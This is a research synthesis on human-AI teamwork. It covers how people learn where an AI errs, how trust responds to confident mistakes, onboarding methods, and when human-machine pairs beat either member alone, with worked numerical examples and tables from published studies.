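Users have to learn the machine's error boundary, which is the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong, described in terms they can recognise. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested which boundaries are easy to learn. Online workers watched coloured shapes pass along an assembly line while an AI called Marvin recommended whether each one was defective. They could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, so accepting made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

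The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so workers could not judge the shapes themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Each condition had 25 workers. The researchers then dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless work, but this may also have removed some people who were trying but learned slowly.

One worker's record shows how uneven the learning was. Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to reject small red circles but still accepted small blue ones. After further losses, the worker began to reject those too, but mistakenly accepted one more small red circle before treating all small circles alike. Most of the mistakes came before round 45.

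Teams scored higher when Marvin made errors on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when it made errors on two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also tended to be lower when the shapes had more visible features, which gave workers more possible patterns to consider.

Workers also learned better when the errors were consistent. In some conditions Marvin was always right outside its weak area but wrong only 85% or 70% of the time inside it, and workers' choices still improved with practice. When Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the area and 15% of the time outside it, workers hardly improved, and only about half of them chose the best action late in the game. The payments may partly explain this. Accepting outside the weak area now earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never erred there, so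 a worker who gave up and always pressed "compute" lost very little.

There has been little follow-up. *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 conference paper, still reports that little prior research has compared patterns of AI errors.

A machine's errors can also look random to a user when they depend on information the user can't see, and more experience with the machine won't reveal the pattern. Bansal and colleagues point out that a doctor may know things about a patient that are missing from the electronic record, while the AI may have more recent test results than the doctor. A confidence signal could be especially valuable in such cases because it can reflect information that only the machine has.

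### When an update moves the boundary

People who have learned where a machine fails can get worse results with it after it improves. Suppose a classifier is right about all 80 daytime images in a set of 100 and wrong about all 20 night-time ones. Its user has learned to classify the night images and gets 16 of them right, so together they get 96. An update then makes the classifier right about every night image but wrong about ten daytime ones. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but if the user keeps classifying the night images, the combined score falls to 70 + 16 = 86. Even a user who notices the change and leaves every image to the classifier gets only 90.

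In a companion paper on updates, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues showed experimentally that a more accurate version can hurt a team in this way. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right, which is 70 out of 80 in the example. They suggest that developers train new versions with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. The penalty may lower accuracy somewhat, and it matters most where users have had time to learn the old boundary.

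### How people generalise from what they have seen

Nobody can try a language model on every question, so people try a few and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests.

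For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change them. A small language model, BERT, predicted these changes from the text better than larger and newer models did. That the changes can be predicted shows that people generalise in regular ways. Vafa and colleagues compare this with how people judge one another's expertise. If someone can answer college physics questions, people assume that person can do elementary mathematics, but they infer nothing about the person's knowledge of Japanese literature.

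Inferring a machine's other abilities from the ones they have seen misleads people when those abilities are arranged differently from a person's. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user correctly gives the first model only arithmetic, but sees the second solve a hard calculus problem and trusts it with all mathematics. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, and the second gives 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is worse off with the second model, although it can do everything the first can.

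Vafa and colleagues found this reversal with real models. When mistakes had minor consequences, larger models matched people's expectations better. When the consequences were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them, because a short trial made people overconfident. The researchers predicted people's choices from the survey data and did not observe people assigning real work. Models have improved greatly since, so the result may not hold for current ones.

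### What a few confident errors do

People also have to learn how much to trust a machine's stated confidence. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a 60-question betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). A simulated AI answered each question and gave its confidence. The player judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so players could not look up the answers.

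Normally the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A player who believed every answer with a confidence of at least 45% would have judged about 91% of them correctly. Players who saw only normal answers averaged 89%, so they had learned to use the AI's confidence almost as well as possible.

Another group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones. These players bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for the first group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly. These averages may include the five misleading answers, which could account for much of the drop in accuracy. A third group, which saw five right answers with very low confidence, lost less trust.

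A further experiment varied the number of confident errors and counted only what players earned after the errors had ended. Players who saw no errors earned 207 cents, those who saw five earned 158, and those who saw nine earned 118. After question 40, players who had seen five errors could again tell which answers to believe. They judged 90% of answers correctly, compared with 92% for players who had seen none. But they were less willing to act on their judgment, betting 5.3 cents on average compared with 6.8.

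The players' caution was reasonable, because they could not know that the confident errors were over. Nothing about the questions seemed to distinguish the misleading ones, so players could not limit their distrust to one kind of question. By contrast, a supervisor who discovers that a robot's confident failures all happen on wet floors can still trust its reports elsewhere.

These results are also relevant to the proposal to exaggerate a machine's confidence. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study how miscalibrated confidence figures affect people over time, so exaggeration that helps at first could do lasting damage.

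### Learning faster when two confidences line up

A person who sees a machine's confidence usually has some confidence of their own, and has to learn what to do with each combination of the two. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows mathematically when this becomes easier. For example, a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a disease might have four levels of confidence that a patient has it, and a classifier might have ten. That makes 40 combinations, and in the worst case the doctor has to learn separately what to do in each.

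The doctor's confidence and the classifier's confidence are aligned if the disease never becomes less common when one or both rise and neither falls. They would not be aligned if, among patients about whom the doctor is fairly sure, 60% of those the classifier puts at 70% were ill but only 40% of those it puts at 80% were. When they are aligned, each of the doctor's four confidence levels has a single cut-off in the classifier's confidence, above which treatment is the better choice. The doctor then has to learn four cut-offs instead of 40 separate decisions.

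Corvelo Benz and colleagues measure a learner's performance by its regret, the total benefit it loses compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. If there are H human confidence levels, B machine confidence levels and T cases, then without alignment every learner faces some situation in which regret grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, their algorithm keeps regret within a constant multiple of √(H × T × log T). This limit does not depend on B, so a machine could report its confidence in finer steps without making the rule slower to learn.

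The proof assumes yes-or-no predictions and decisions, a machine that never changes, and a learner who finds out the right answer whatever they decide. The last assumption often fails in practice. For example, a doctor who withholds a treatment may never learn whether it would have worked.

The researchers also ran their algorithm on records from two studies with people, one with 703 participants in a card game and one with 471 participants in four tasks, such as spotting sarcasm or recognising cities. Alignment was imperfect in these data, but algorithms that relied on it still lost less while learning than one that treated every combination separately, except in a task about predicting incomes. However, the learners were algorithms, and people may not learn by adjusting cut-offs. The algorithms also learned how to use a signal, which would not help if the signal disappeared.

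### Drawing a map of weak areas

Developers can spare users some trial and error by working out a machine's weak areas in advance. They sort held-out cases into groups by something the user can recognise beforehand, such as the type of ground. For each group they calculate the machine's success rate, its average confidence and, if possible, a person's success rate on the same kind of case. They merge groups that are too small to measure. They then check the results on fresh cases, because if they try enough groupings, some groups will look weak by chance.

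The table gives an invented map for the rescue robot, based on 400 runs.

| Ground | Runs | Robot's average confidence | Robot's success rate | Person's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry concrete | 200 | 95% | 96% | 90% |
| Loose rubble | 100 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Wet tile | 60 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Steep ramp | 40 | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| All ground | 400 | 79% | 73.5% | 74% |

In the bottom row, the robot appears slightly overconfident and about as good as a person, which doesn't help in deciding who should drive. The other rows are far more useful for that. The robot is weak on ramps, and its confidence there is suitably low. It is also weak on wet tile but confident there, so users can find this weakness only in the record of failures, not on a map based on confidence alone. Rubble is another weak area, but handing control to a person there would make things worse.

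If a supervisor took over whenever the robot's confidence was 60% or less, the supervisor would drive on rubble and ramps, and the pair would succeed in 290 of the 400 runs, fewer than the 294 the robot succeeds in alone. If the supervisor instead used the map and took over on wet tile and ramps, the pair would succeed in 328.

Grouping by confidence has the advantage of needing no marked results. Kim and Moon's test with unlabelled questions gave a modest indication of where a model was unusually weak. Such an indication might help a team choose which groups to test properly first.

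Averages can also hide differences within a group. The robot's 50% on wet tile might mean that it always succeeds in daylight and always fails in the dark, in which case the supervisor should take over only in the dark. Splitting the runs by lighting would reveal this, but each split leaves fewer runs in each group. Even with all 60 runs, the true success rate on wet tile could plausibly be from about 37% to 63%.

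Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, give a real example of a misleading average. Their AI looked for traffic lights in blurred road images and was right 78% of the time overall. It was right on 86% of images with no traffic lights and 90% of those with more than five, but only 62% of those with one to four. The information card for users gave people's accuracy only as an average, 72%, so it did not show whether a person would do better than the AI on images with one to four lights.

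People can only test groupings they have thought of, and they may miss an important one. Mozannar and colleagues therefore used a program to search for groups. It converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images with similar content get similar numbers. It then looks for clusters of similar images where people would gain most by starting to use the AI or by no longer using it. It needs records of the correct answers, the AI's answers, people's answers without help, and how often people chose to use the AI. It rejects clusters too small, too large or too mixed to support a single piece of advice.

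A language model then describes each cluster by comparing a sample of images from inside it with some from outside. The program looks for images that the description gets wrong and returns them to the model, which tries again. In one case, the model first described a highway at night in various kinds of weather. The program found an image outside the cluster that resembled this description, a city street at night full of cars. After two rounds, the description specified a clear, uncongested highway.

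These automatic maps can improve decisions even when they are inaccurate. When the researchers planted known weak areas in simulated data, the program's clusters matched them poorly, scoring between 0.02 and 0.17 on three datasets, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Users should be wary of assuming that such a description shows exactly where the machine makes errors.

### Teaching people the map

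Instead of describing the weak areas, designers can let people work them out from well-chosen examples. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) assume that people apply a lesson from one case to similar cases and otherwise follow their old habits. Their program picks the example that would prevent the most errors if people learned this way, then the next most useful one, and so on. For each example, the learner answers a question, sees the correct answer and the AI's answer, compares two contrasting cases, and writes down a rule about when to trust the AI.

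The researchers tested this with questions about passages from Wikipedia. They simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty people studied nine examples and then faced 15 new questions. They could answer each question themselves or leave it to the AI, without seeing the AI's answer. This is close to the test of lasting knowledge described earlier, except that the AI had never shown its confidence and people could reread their notes.

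Half of the 50 participants wrote accurate rules, such as that the AI was good at a particular topic. Others wrote rules that were too broad or irrelevant. With a different method of choosing examples, only 14 of 50 wrote accurate rules. The people with accurate rules scored 62.8 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, and the rest scored 53.5. Part of that gap may be because more careful participants did better at both stages.

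The taught group scored 58.2 overall, against 57.6 for an untaught group that had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. Taught people had apparently learned when to rely on themselves but not when to rely on the AI. They did better than the untaught group on the questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6 against 57.6) and worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8).

The 2023 study replaced people's own rules with the program's written descriptions. Learners tried an example from each cluster, then saw the description, the advice, and how accurate people and the AI were on that cluster. The test used blurred images and about 50 people per condition, all of whom could see the AI's answer and confidence score.

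| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% |
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% |
| With AI, after lessons | 82.6% |
| With AI and advice on each image | 81.4% |
| With AI, after lessons, and with advice on each image | 79.9% |

Only the lessons without added advice produced a significant gain over people who just had the AI. The confidence score alone had not helped, so the lessons apparently gave people something that the score did not. But the differences between lessons, advice and both together are too small to rank them. Simpler lessons based on a different clustering method reached 80.4%.

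The same method did not improve accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where the AI was right 72.9% of the time and people alone 52.8%. People with the AI scored 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. Advice on each question seemed to lower the score, to 69.8%, but the drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI's explanations, which sometimes expressed uncertainty, had already shown people when to doubt it. The lessons may also have had less to add because the AI was much more accurate than people alone.

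Developers often discover a system's weak areas while testing it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposes passing this knowledge on to users through "behavior descriptions", which are statements of how an AI performs on particular subgroups of cases. These take less work than a teaching course, but they cover only the weaknesses the developers have noticed.

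People can also use a description of a weak area to avoid it, which they cannot do with a confidence figure alone. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports on a strategy game in which researchers planted faults in an AI that commanded soldiers. One fault made the soldiers stop attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this lured the enemies elsewhere and kept using the AI. With only a low-confidence warning, they could have known to take over, but not that moving the enemy would solve the problem. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may sometimes make a better partner than a more capable one with complicated faults.

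### Success rates for household robots

It is harder to learn where a robot is weak when it will attempt almost anything. Robot foundation models are general-purpose models that let a robot follow requests such as "put the tea in the refrigerator", including requests it has never carried out. Developers usually publish a success rate for each task they have tested. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how people without robotics training interpret these rates.

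The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Each participant considered 16 kitchen tasks and saw different combinations of four pieces of information: the robot's estimated success rate on the task, the most likely way it would fail, and the same two facts from earlier attempts at a similar task. Participants then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, chosen at random according to its real success rate. The estimates were actually test results, so they were probably more accurate than a real robot's forecasts would be.

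All four kinds of information made people feel better informed, but only the estimate for the task itself significantly improved their predictions. With it, they were right 61.9% of the time. This is a poor score, because the robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average, so someone who always predicted success would have done better. The scoring may be partly to blame. The researchers inferred predictions from people's confidence in the robot, counting agreement that they were confident as a prediction of success and a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. The result shows that people adjust their predictions in the right direction when given a success rate, but not that they use it well.

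Seeing the success rate on a similar task made people feel better informed but did not make their predictions significantly more accurate. In nineteen comments, people said the usefulness of this rate depended on how similar the tasks were, which is hard for a user to judge. Two kitchen tasks may look alike to a person but require quite different skills from a robot.

Descriptions of likely failures did not significantly improve predictions either, yet 63% of participants found the robot's estimated failures useful and 71% found past failures useful. The descriptions can still help people prepare, since someone who knows that a robot may drop a vase can stand ready to catch it. Sheidlower and colleagues also had 14 people watch a real robot put cans of soup on a shelf, and one worried about a can falling on a ceramic tile floor. That person could not learn from a success rate whether a failed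 attempt would leave the can on the table or break a tile.

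## When a human and a machine together can beat either alone

Suppose a person and a machine answer the same 100 questions separately, and someone then counts who was right. The numbers are invented.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 |

The machine gets 80 right and the person gets 70. Someone who always knew whose answer to use would get 90, missing only the ten questions that both get wrong. The possible gain over the machine is therefore the ten questions that only the person gets right.

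Actual gains will usually be smaller, because the person may also overrule the machine in the 20 cases that only the machine gets right. If the person overrules it in six of the ten cases where that helps and three of the 20 where it hurts, the pair gets 80 + 6 − 3 = 83 right. If the person overrules it in seven of the 20 instead of three, the pair gets 79, fewer than the machine alone. Because overruling would hurt in twice as many cases as it would help, the pair beats the machine only if the person is more than twice as likely to overrule it in a case where that helps as in one where it hurts.

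The ceiling falls as the machine improves. If the machine gets 95 cases out of 100 right and the person can answer half of the ones it misses, perfect assignment gains only 2.5 points. The ceiling also depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. If the machine gets 80 right and the person gets 70, these scores alone don't determine how many cases only the person gets right, which could be anything from 0 to 20. It would be 14 if their errors were unrelated, since the person would get 70% of the machine's 20 misses right. The number in the table is only ten, so their errors coincide more often than they would by chance.

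### Choosing one answer or combining two

This ceiling applies when each case goes to one member of the pair. Two people who get different totals for a bill can instead compare their working and find the right total, even if both were wrong. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, distinguish the gain from choosing the right member for each case and the gain from reaching a new answer together. In their example of 25 decisions, the AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including five that both get wrong. Choosing the right member each time would correct eight of the AI's errors. The other five require an answer that neither gave alone. For example, a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that reports no cancer might pool what each has noticed and correctly diagnose a benign tumour.

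Hemmer and colleagues measured both kinds of gain in an experiment with 101 people, who estimated the prices of 15 houses and then adjusted an AI's estimates. Everyone had the same table of facts as the AI, and about half of them also had a photograph that the AI did not have.

| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
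| Person adjusting the AI's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Always taking the closer of the two estimates | $120,085 | $101,110 |

Only the people with photographs did significantly better than the AI when they had its help. On their own, they were still much worse than the AI, but the photographs gave them information it didn't have. They captured 45% of the gain available from choosing the closer estimate, compared with 34% for people without photographs. Both groups then lost part of this gain by making some of the AI's other estimates worse.

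Combining a person's evidence with a machine's can also help with a yes-or-no decision that both would get wrong alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Because the disease is rare, a flag from either one means only a 6.5% chance of illness, which might be too low to justify treatment. If their errors are independent, two flags mean an 83.1% chance. A rule that chose between the doctor's decision and the AI's would treat no one in this example, but a rule that combined their evidence would treat patients flagged by both.

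### Merging two levels of confidence

The simplest way to merge two opinions is to multiply their odds. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the machine is 80% sure of yes, and the person is 70% sure of no. The odds of yes are 4 to 1 according to the machine and 3 to 7 according to the person. Multiplying them gives 12 to 7, or a 63% chance of yes. If the person had instead been 70% sure of yes, the result would have been 28 to 3, or 90%.

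This calculation requires both members to give well-calibrated probabilities and make unrelated errors. People usually express confidence more roughly than that, and people and machines often find the same cases hard. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a model that allows for both problems. They tested it on 4,800 distorted photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as clocks and bears. A group of 145 people labelled the photographs, with at least six answers for each one, and rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers gave a probability for each of the 16 labels.

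The model assumes that a person and a machine each have a hidden score for every label, and that the correct label tends to score higher than the others. It calculates the machine's scores from its probabilities, but has to infer the person's from one answer and one confidence rating. Using pictures with known labels, the model estimates how high each member's scores tend to be for right and wrong labels, how people's scores translate into low, medium or high confidence, and how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated. For a new picture, it calculates which label best accounts for what both members reported. A high-confidence answer from either member can therefore outweigh a low-confidence answer from the other, but agreement counts for less when the two tend to make the same mistakes.

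The benefit can be calculated from each member's signal strength, which is the gap between its average scores for right and wrong labels divided by the spread of its scores. If the person's strength is *p*, the machine's is *m*, and the correlation between their scores is *ρ*, then

joint strength = √[(*p*² + *m*² − 2*ρpm*) / (1 − *ρ*²)].

The next table applies this to an invented task with two labels. The machine has a strength of 2, so it is right 92.1% of the time on its own.

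| Partner | Partner's accuracy alone | Correlation | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second machine | 92.1% | 0.7 | 93.7% |
| Good person | 89.8% | 0.4 | 94.6% |
| Good person | 89.8% | 0.7 | 92.9% |
| Weaker person | 85.6% | 0.4 | 93.5% |

The good person is less accurate than the second machine but a better partner at a correlation of 0.4, because the two machines make more of the same mistakes. At a correlation of 0.7 the person adds less than one point. The weaker person still helps, but slightly less than a second machine would. A weaker partner adds nothing at all when the correlation equals the ratio of the two strengths, so a person with half the machine's strength is no help at a correlation of 0.5. (Beyond that point the formula gives gains again, because a program can use the weak partner to subtract out errors that both share.)

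The correlations in the table are close to those Steyvers and colleagues estimated, which were about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. They use "complementarity" differently from this report, requiring a mixed pair to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. Mixed pairs did this only when the person and the machine were fairly close in accuracy. A mixed pair that included AlexNet, the weakest classifier, did not always beat two people.

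Merging people's and machines' answers worked better when confidence was taken into account. For the most distorted pictures, accuracy was 63.6% without any confidence information, 68.6% with people's confidence ratings, 70.7% with the machines' probabilities, and 72.2% with both. The machines' probabilities may have helped more partly because they covered all 16 labels, while people rated their confidence in only one.

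### When a person does the merging

Steyvers and colleagues had a program merge answers that people and machines gave separately. In most real systems, though, the person sees the machine's answer and decides how to use it. This extra information can make a person's decision worse, although it could never hurt an ideal decision-maker, who could ignore it.

Amin and colleagues analyse what economists call correlation neglect. A doctor reads an X-ray, and an AI that has analysed the same X-ray agrees. If the doctor treats this as an independent second opinion, they count the same evidence twice and become too sure. The harm depends on what share of the AI's information the person already has.

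In Amin and colleagues' model, a person does not recognise which evidence they share with an AI. The AI always improves this person's decisions if the overlap is below one half. With more overlap, a weak AI makes the decisions worse. Whatever the overlap, a strong enough AI does better alone than with the person. Suppose the person's own information is worth as much as what everyone knew beforehand, and the overlap is two thirds. The pair then beats both members only if the AI's information is worth between about 0.67 and 1.11 times the person's. With an overlap of three quarters or more, the pair never beats both. Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI will eventually do better alone if it keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This follows from the bias they assume, so teaching people to recognise shared evidence would delay the point at which the AI does better alone.

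*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) suggests that people can waste much of the useful information in an AI's predictions. It analyzed real decisions about videos and measured how useful each set of answers would be to an ideal decision-maker. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's unaided answers contained about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their final answers contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions themselves.

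### Why no simple rule is safe everywhere

A fixed rule meant to avoid these human errors, such as averaging the two probabilities or following whichever member is more confident, can do worse than both members, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. The invented example below has 100 yes-or-no questions.

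| Person's probability of yes | Machine's probability of yes | Questions | Correct answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 72 | 72 |
| 90% | 40% | 8 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 8 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 12 | 8 |

Suppose a person and a machine each estimate the probability that the answer is yes for the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are calibrated. Each says 90% for 80 questions, of which 72 are yes, and 40% for the other 20, of which eight are yes. Alone, each gets 84 questions right by answering yes whenever its probability is above one half and no otherwise. They disagree on 16 questions, and the more confident member is wrong on all of them, so following that member lowers the score to 76. Averaging their probabilities gives the same result.

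The theorem covers any number of members and rests on these assumptions:

- The questions have two possible answers, and the score is the share answered correctly.
- Every member's probabilities are calibrated.
- The rule sees only those probabilities and always gives the same answer for the same set of them.
- The rule must never do worse than the least accurate member, in any situation that fits the other assumptions.

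Under these conditions, the only safe rules are those that always follow the same member unless another is completely certain. A calibrated member who gives a probability of 0% or 100% is never wrong, so the rule can safely follow them. Even 99% is not enough, because a probability that is calibrated over all cases may be badly wrong over the cases where the other member disagrees. In the table, the person's 90% is correct on average, but the true probability is zero when the machine's estimate is 40%.

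The theorem implies that probabilities alone cannot rule out averaging doing badly, but not that it usually does. Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of extra knowledge that can rule it out. One is knowing that the members' errors are independent, which a designer can rarely guarantee for a person and a machine. The other is knowing how the members' probabilities, taken together, relate to the correct answers, which a designer can learn from past cases.

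Someone with a good record of the cases in the table would answer no whenever the members disagree and yes whenever they agree, even when both put the chance of yes at 40%. This rule gets 96 cases right. Choosing the better member's answer in every case would get only 92, because in eight cases both members lean towards no when the correct answer is yes. The Bayesian model gets around the theorem in the same way, by learning from pictures with known labels.

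In this deliberately perverse example, yes is more likely when both members doubt it than when one is confident. This pattern would violate the alignment condition that Corvelo Benz and colleagues used to speed up learning. A designer can check for the pattern, but only with a record of cases where both members gave their confidence and someone later established the right answer.

### How little a person needs to know about a new machine

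Often there is no record of the machine's accuracy, because the machine is new or the answers take years to arrive. A scientist can ask a language model to forecast the results of 1,000 experiments in an afternoon, but has to run the experiments to find out how good the forecasts are. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines when someone without this record can use the AI and be sure of doing no worse than they would alone.

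In the basic model, the person knows how reliable their own forecasts are and how they vary with the AI's, but not how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. They believe only that the AI's forecasts are positively related to the truth. If the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated or negatively correlated, that belief is enough for the person to improve their forecast. They use their own forecast to predict the AI's, then move their forecast slightly in the direction in which the AI's actual forecast differs from that prediction.

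If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain is possible only when

γ < δ × (variance of the person's error ÷ total variance of the person's forecasts).

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two members' errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If δ is 0.5 and error accounts for 30% of the variation in the person's forecasts, γ must be below 0.15. For an expert whose forecasts are only 10% error, γ must be below 0.05. The more accurate the person is, the less the AI's errors can covary with theirs. Byun and Wilder compare the pair only with the person alone, so meeting their condition does not ensure that the pair beats the AI alone.

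One study tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on two sets of forecasts: ForecastBench, which has 7,383 human forecasts of real events, and a set about the results of 43 social science survey experiments. When the models were given no special prompts, human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.963 for the events and 0.216 for the surveys. Measured by squared error, the combined forecasts were no better than the best possible adjustment of the human forecasts alone for the events, and about 3% better for the surveys.

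The correlation in errors for the events probably exaggerates how alike people and models are. Two forecasters who give every event a 50% chance make identical errors, because their errors depend only on the outcomes. Any two cautious forecasters of unpredictable events will therefore have highly correlated errors, whatever their methods.

Byun and Wilder then tried prompts meant to make the AI think differently from people. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation into a negative one. That combination, a prompt for contrarian reasoning on the survey task, raised the AI's own squared error by about 23%. Yet the combined forecasts improved, with about 6% less error than the adjusted human forecasts.

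### Testing the conditions on doctors

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) defines two conditions on the final decisions of a human-machine pair. Human correction means that when the final decision sides with the person against the machine, the person is right more often than not. Algorithmic correction is the same condition for decisions that side with the machine against the person. If the pair always accepts an answer both members agree on, it is more accurate than either member alone exactly when both conditions hold. When the machine is the more accurate member, human correction alone is enough.

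These results follow almost directly from counting. In the table of 100 cases at the start of this section, six good interventions and three bad ones satisfied the human correction condition, while six good and seven bad did not. The conditions show what to measure, but checking them requires knowing the correct answers, and they do not show how to produce good interventions.

Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven medical studies, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. The percentages below come from their published counts.

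| Task | Only AI right | Only clinician right | AI alone | Clinician alone | Perfect choice | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 18.3 | 14.4 | 80.2 | 76.3 | 94.6 | 77.3 |
| Heart traces | 20.6 | 9.9 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 79.9 | 66.4 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 19.9 | 9.4 | 83.5 | 73.0 | 92.9 | 77.9 |
| Inflamed bowel | 11.9 | 8.9 | 80.8 | 77.7 | 89.7 | 80.3 |
| Spinal X-rays | 16.3 | 17.4 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 95.1 | 88.2 |
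| Ulcerative colitis | 12.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 | 82.6 | 94.6 | 84.2 |
| Bowel lesions | 10.2 | 14.1 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 87.0 | 80.2 |

Always choosing correctly between the clinician and the AI would have beaten the more accurate of the two by more than eight points in every study. The final decisions beat the more accurate one in only three studies, by about 1.5 to 9.5 points. In those three, the clinicians were initially more accurate than the AI. Where the AI was more accurate, the final decisions were always worse than the AI's, because the clinicians' interventions introduced more errors than they corrected.

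Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. But by their own counts, in the four studies where the pair fell short, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer in 85% to 91% of cases. They also kept their answer in 59% to 84% of cases when they were wrong and the AI was right, so the problem was reluctance to accept correction rather than deference. In the two studies with the largest gains, on spinal X-rays and bowel lesions, clinicians rejected correct advice in only 19% and 23% of such cases.

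Those two studies used real AI systems, while the other five used simulated ones, which may have affected how clinicians treated the advice. The X-ray study was also small, with seven orthopaedists and 288 decisions. In ten cases, the clinician and the AI were both wrong at first but the final decision was right. The AI may have prompted these corrections, or the clinicians may have benefited from a second look.

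### What experiments show on average

The broadest evidence on whether human-machine pairs succeed comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments provided 370 effect sizes, which express the difference between two conditions in standard deviations so that researchers can compare results across different tasks.

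On average, the human and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) and 0.64 standard deviations better than the human alone. AI therefore usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about performance on these tasks would have done better on average to use whichever was stronger alone.

The results varied widely, depending most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the pair outperformed the person alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks.

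| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Recognising birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision. People's accuracy without the AI may matter just as much. The AI raised their accuracy by 14 points on the hotel reviews and by nine points on the birds, but people judging reviews started so far behind the AI that they were still less accurate than it was.

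The kind of task also mattered. Pairs fell short of the better member by 0.27 when they chose from a fixed set of options, but beat the better member by 0.19 when they created something, such as text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not, as it rested on only 34 effect sizes.

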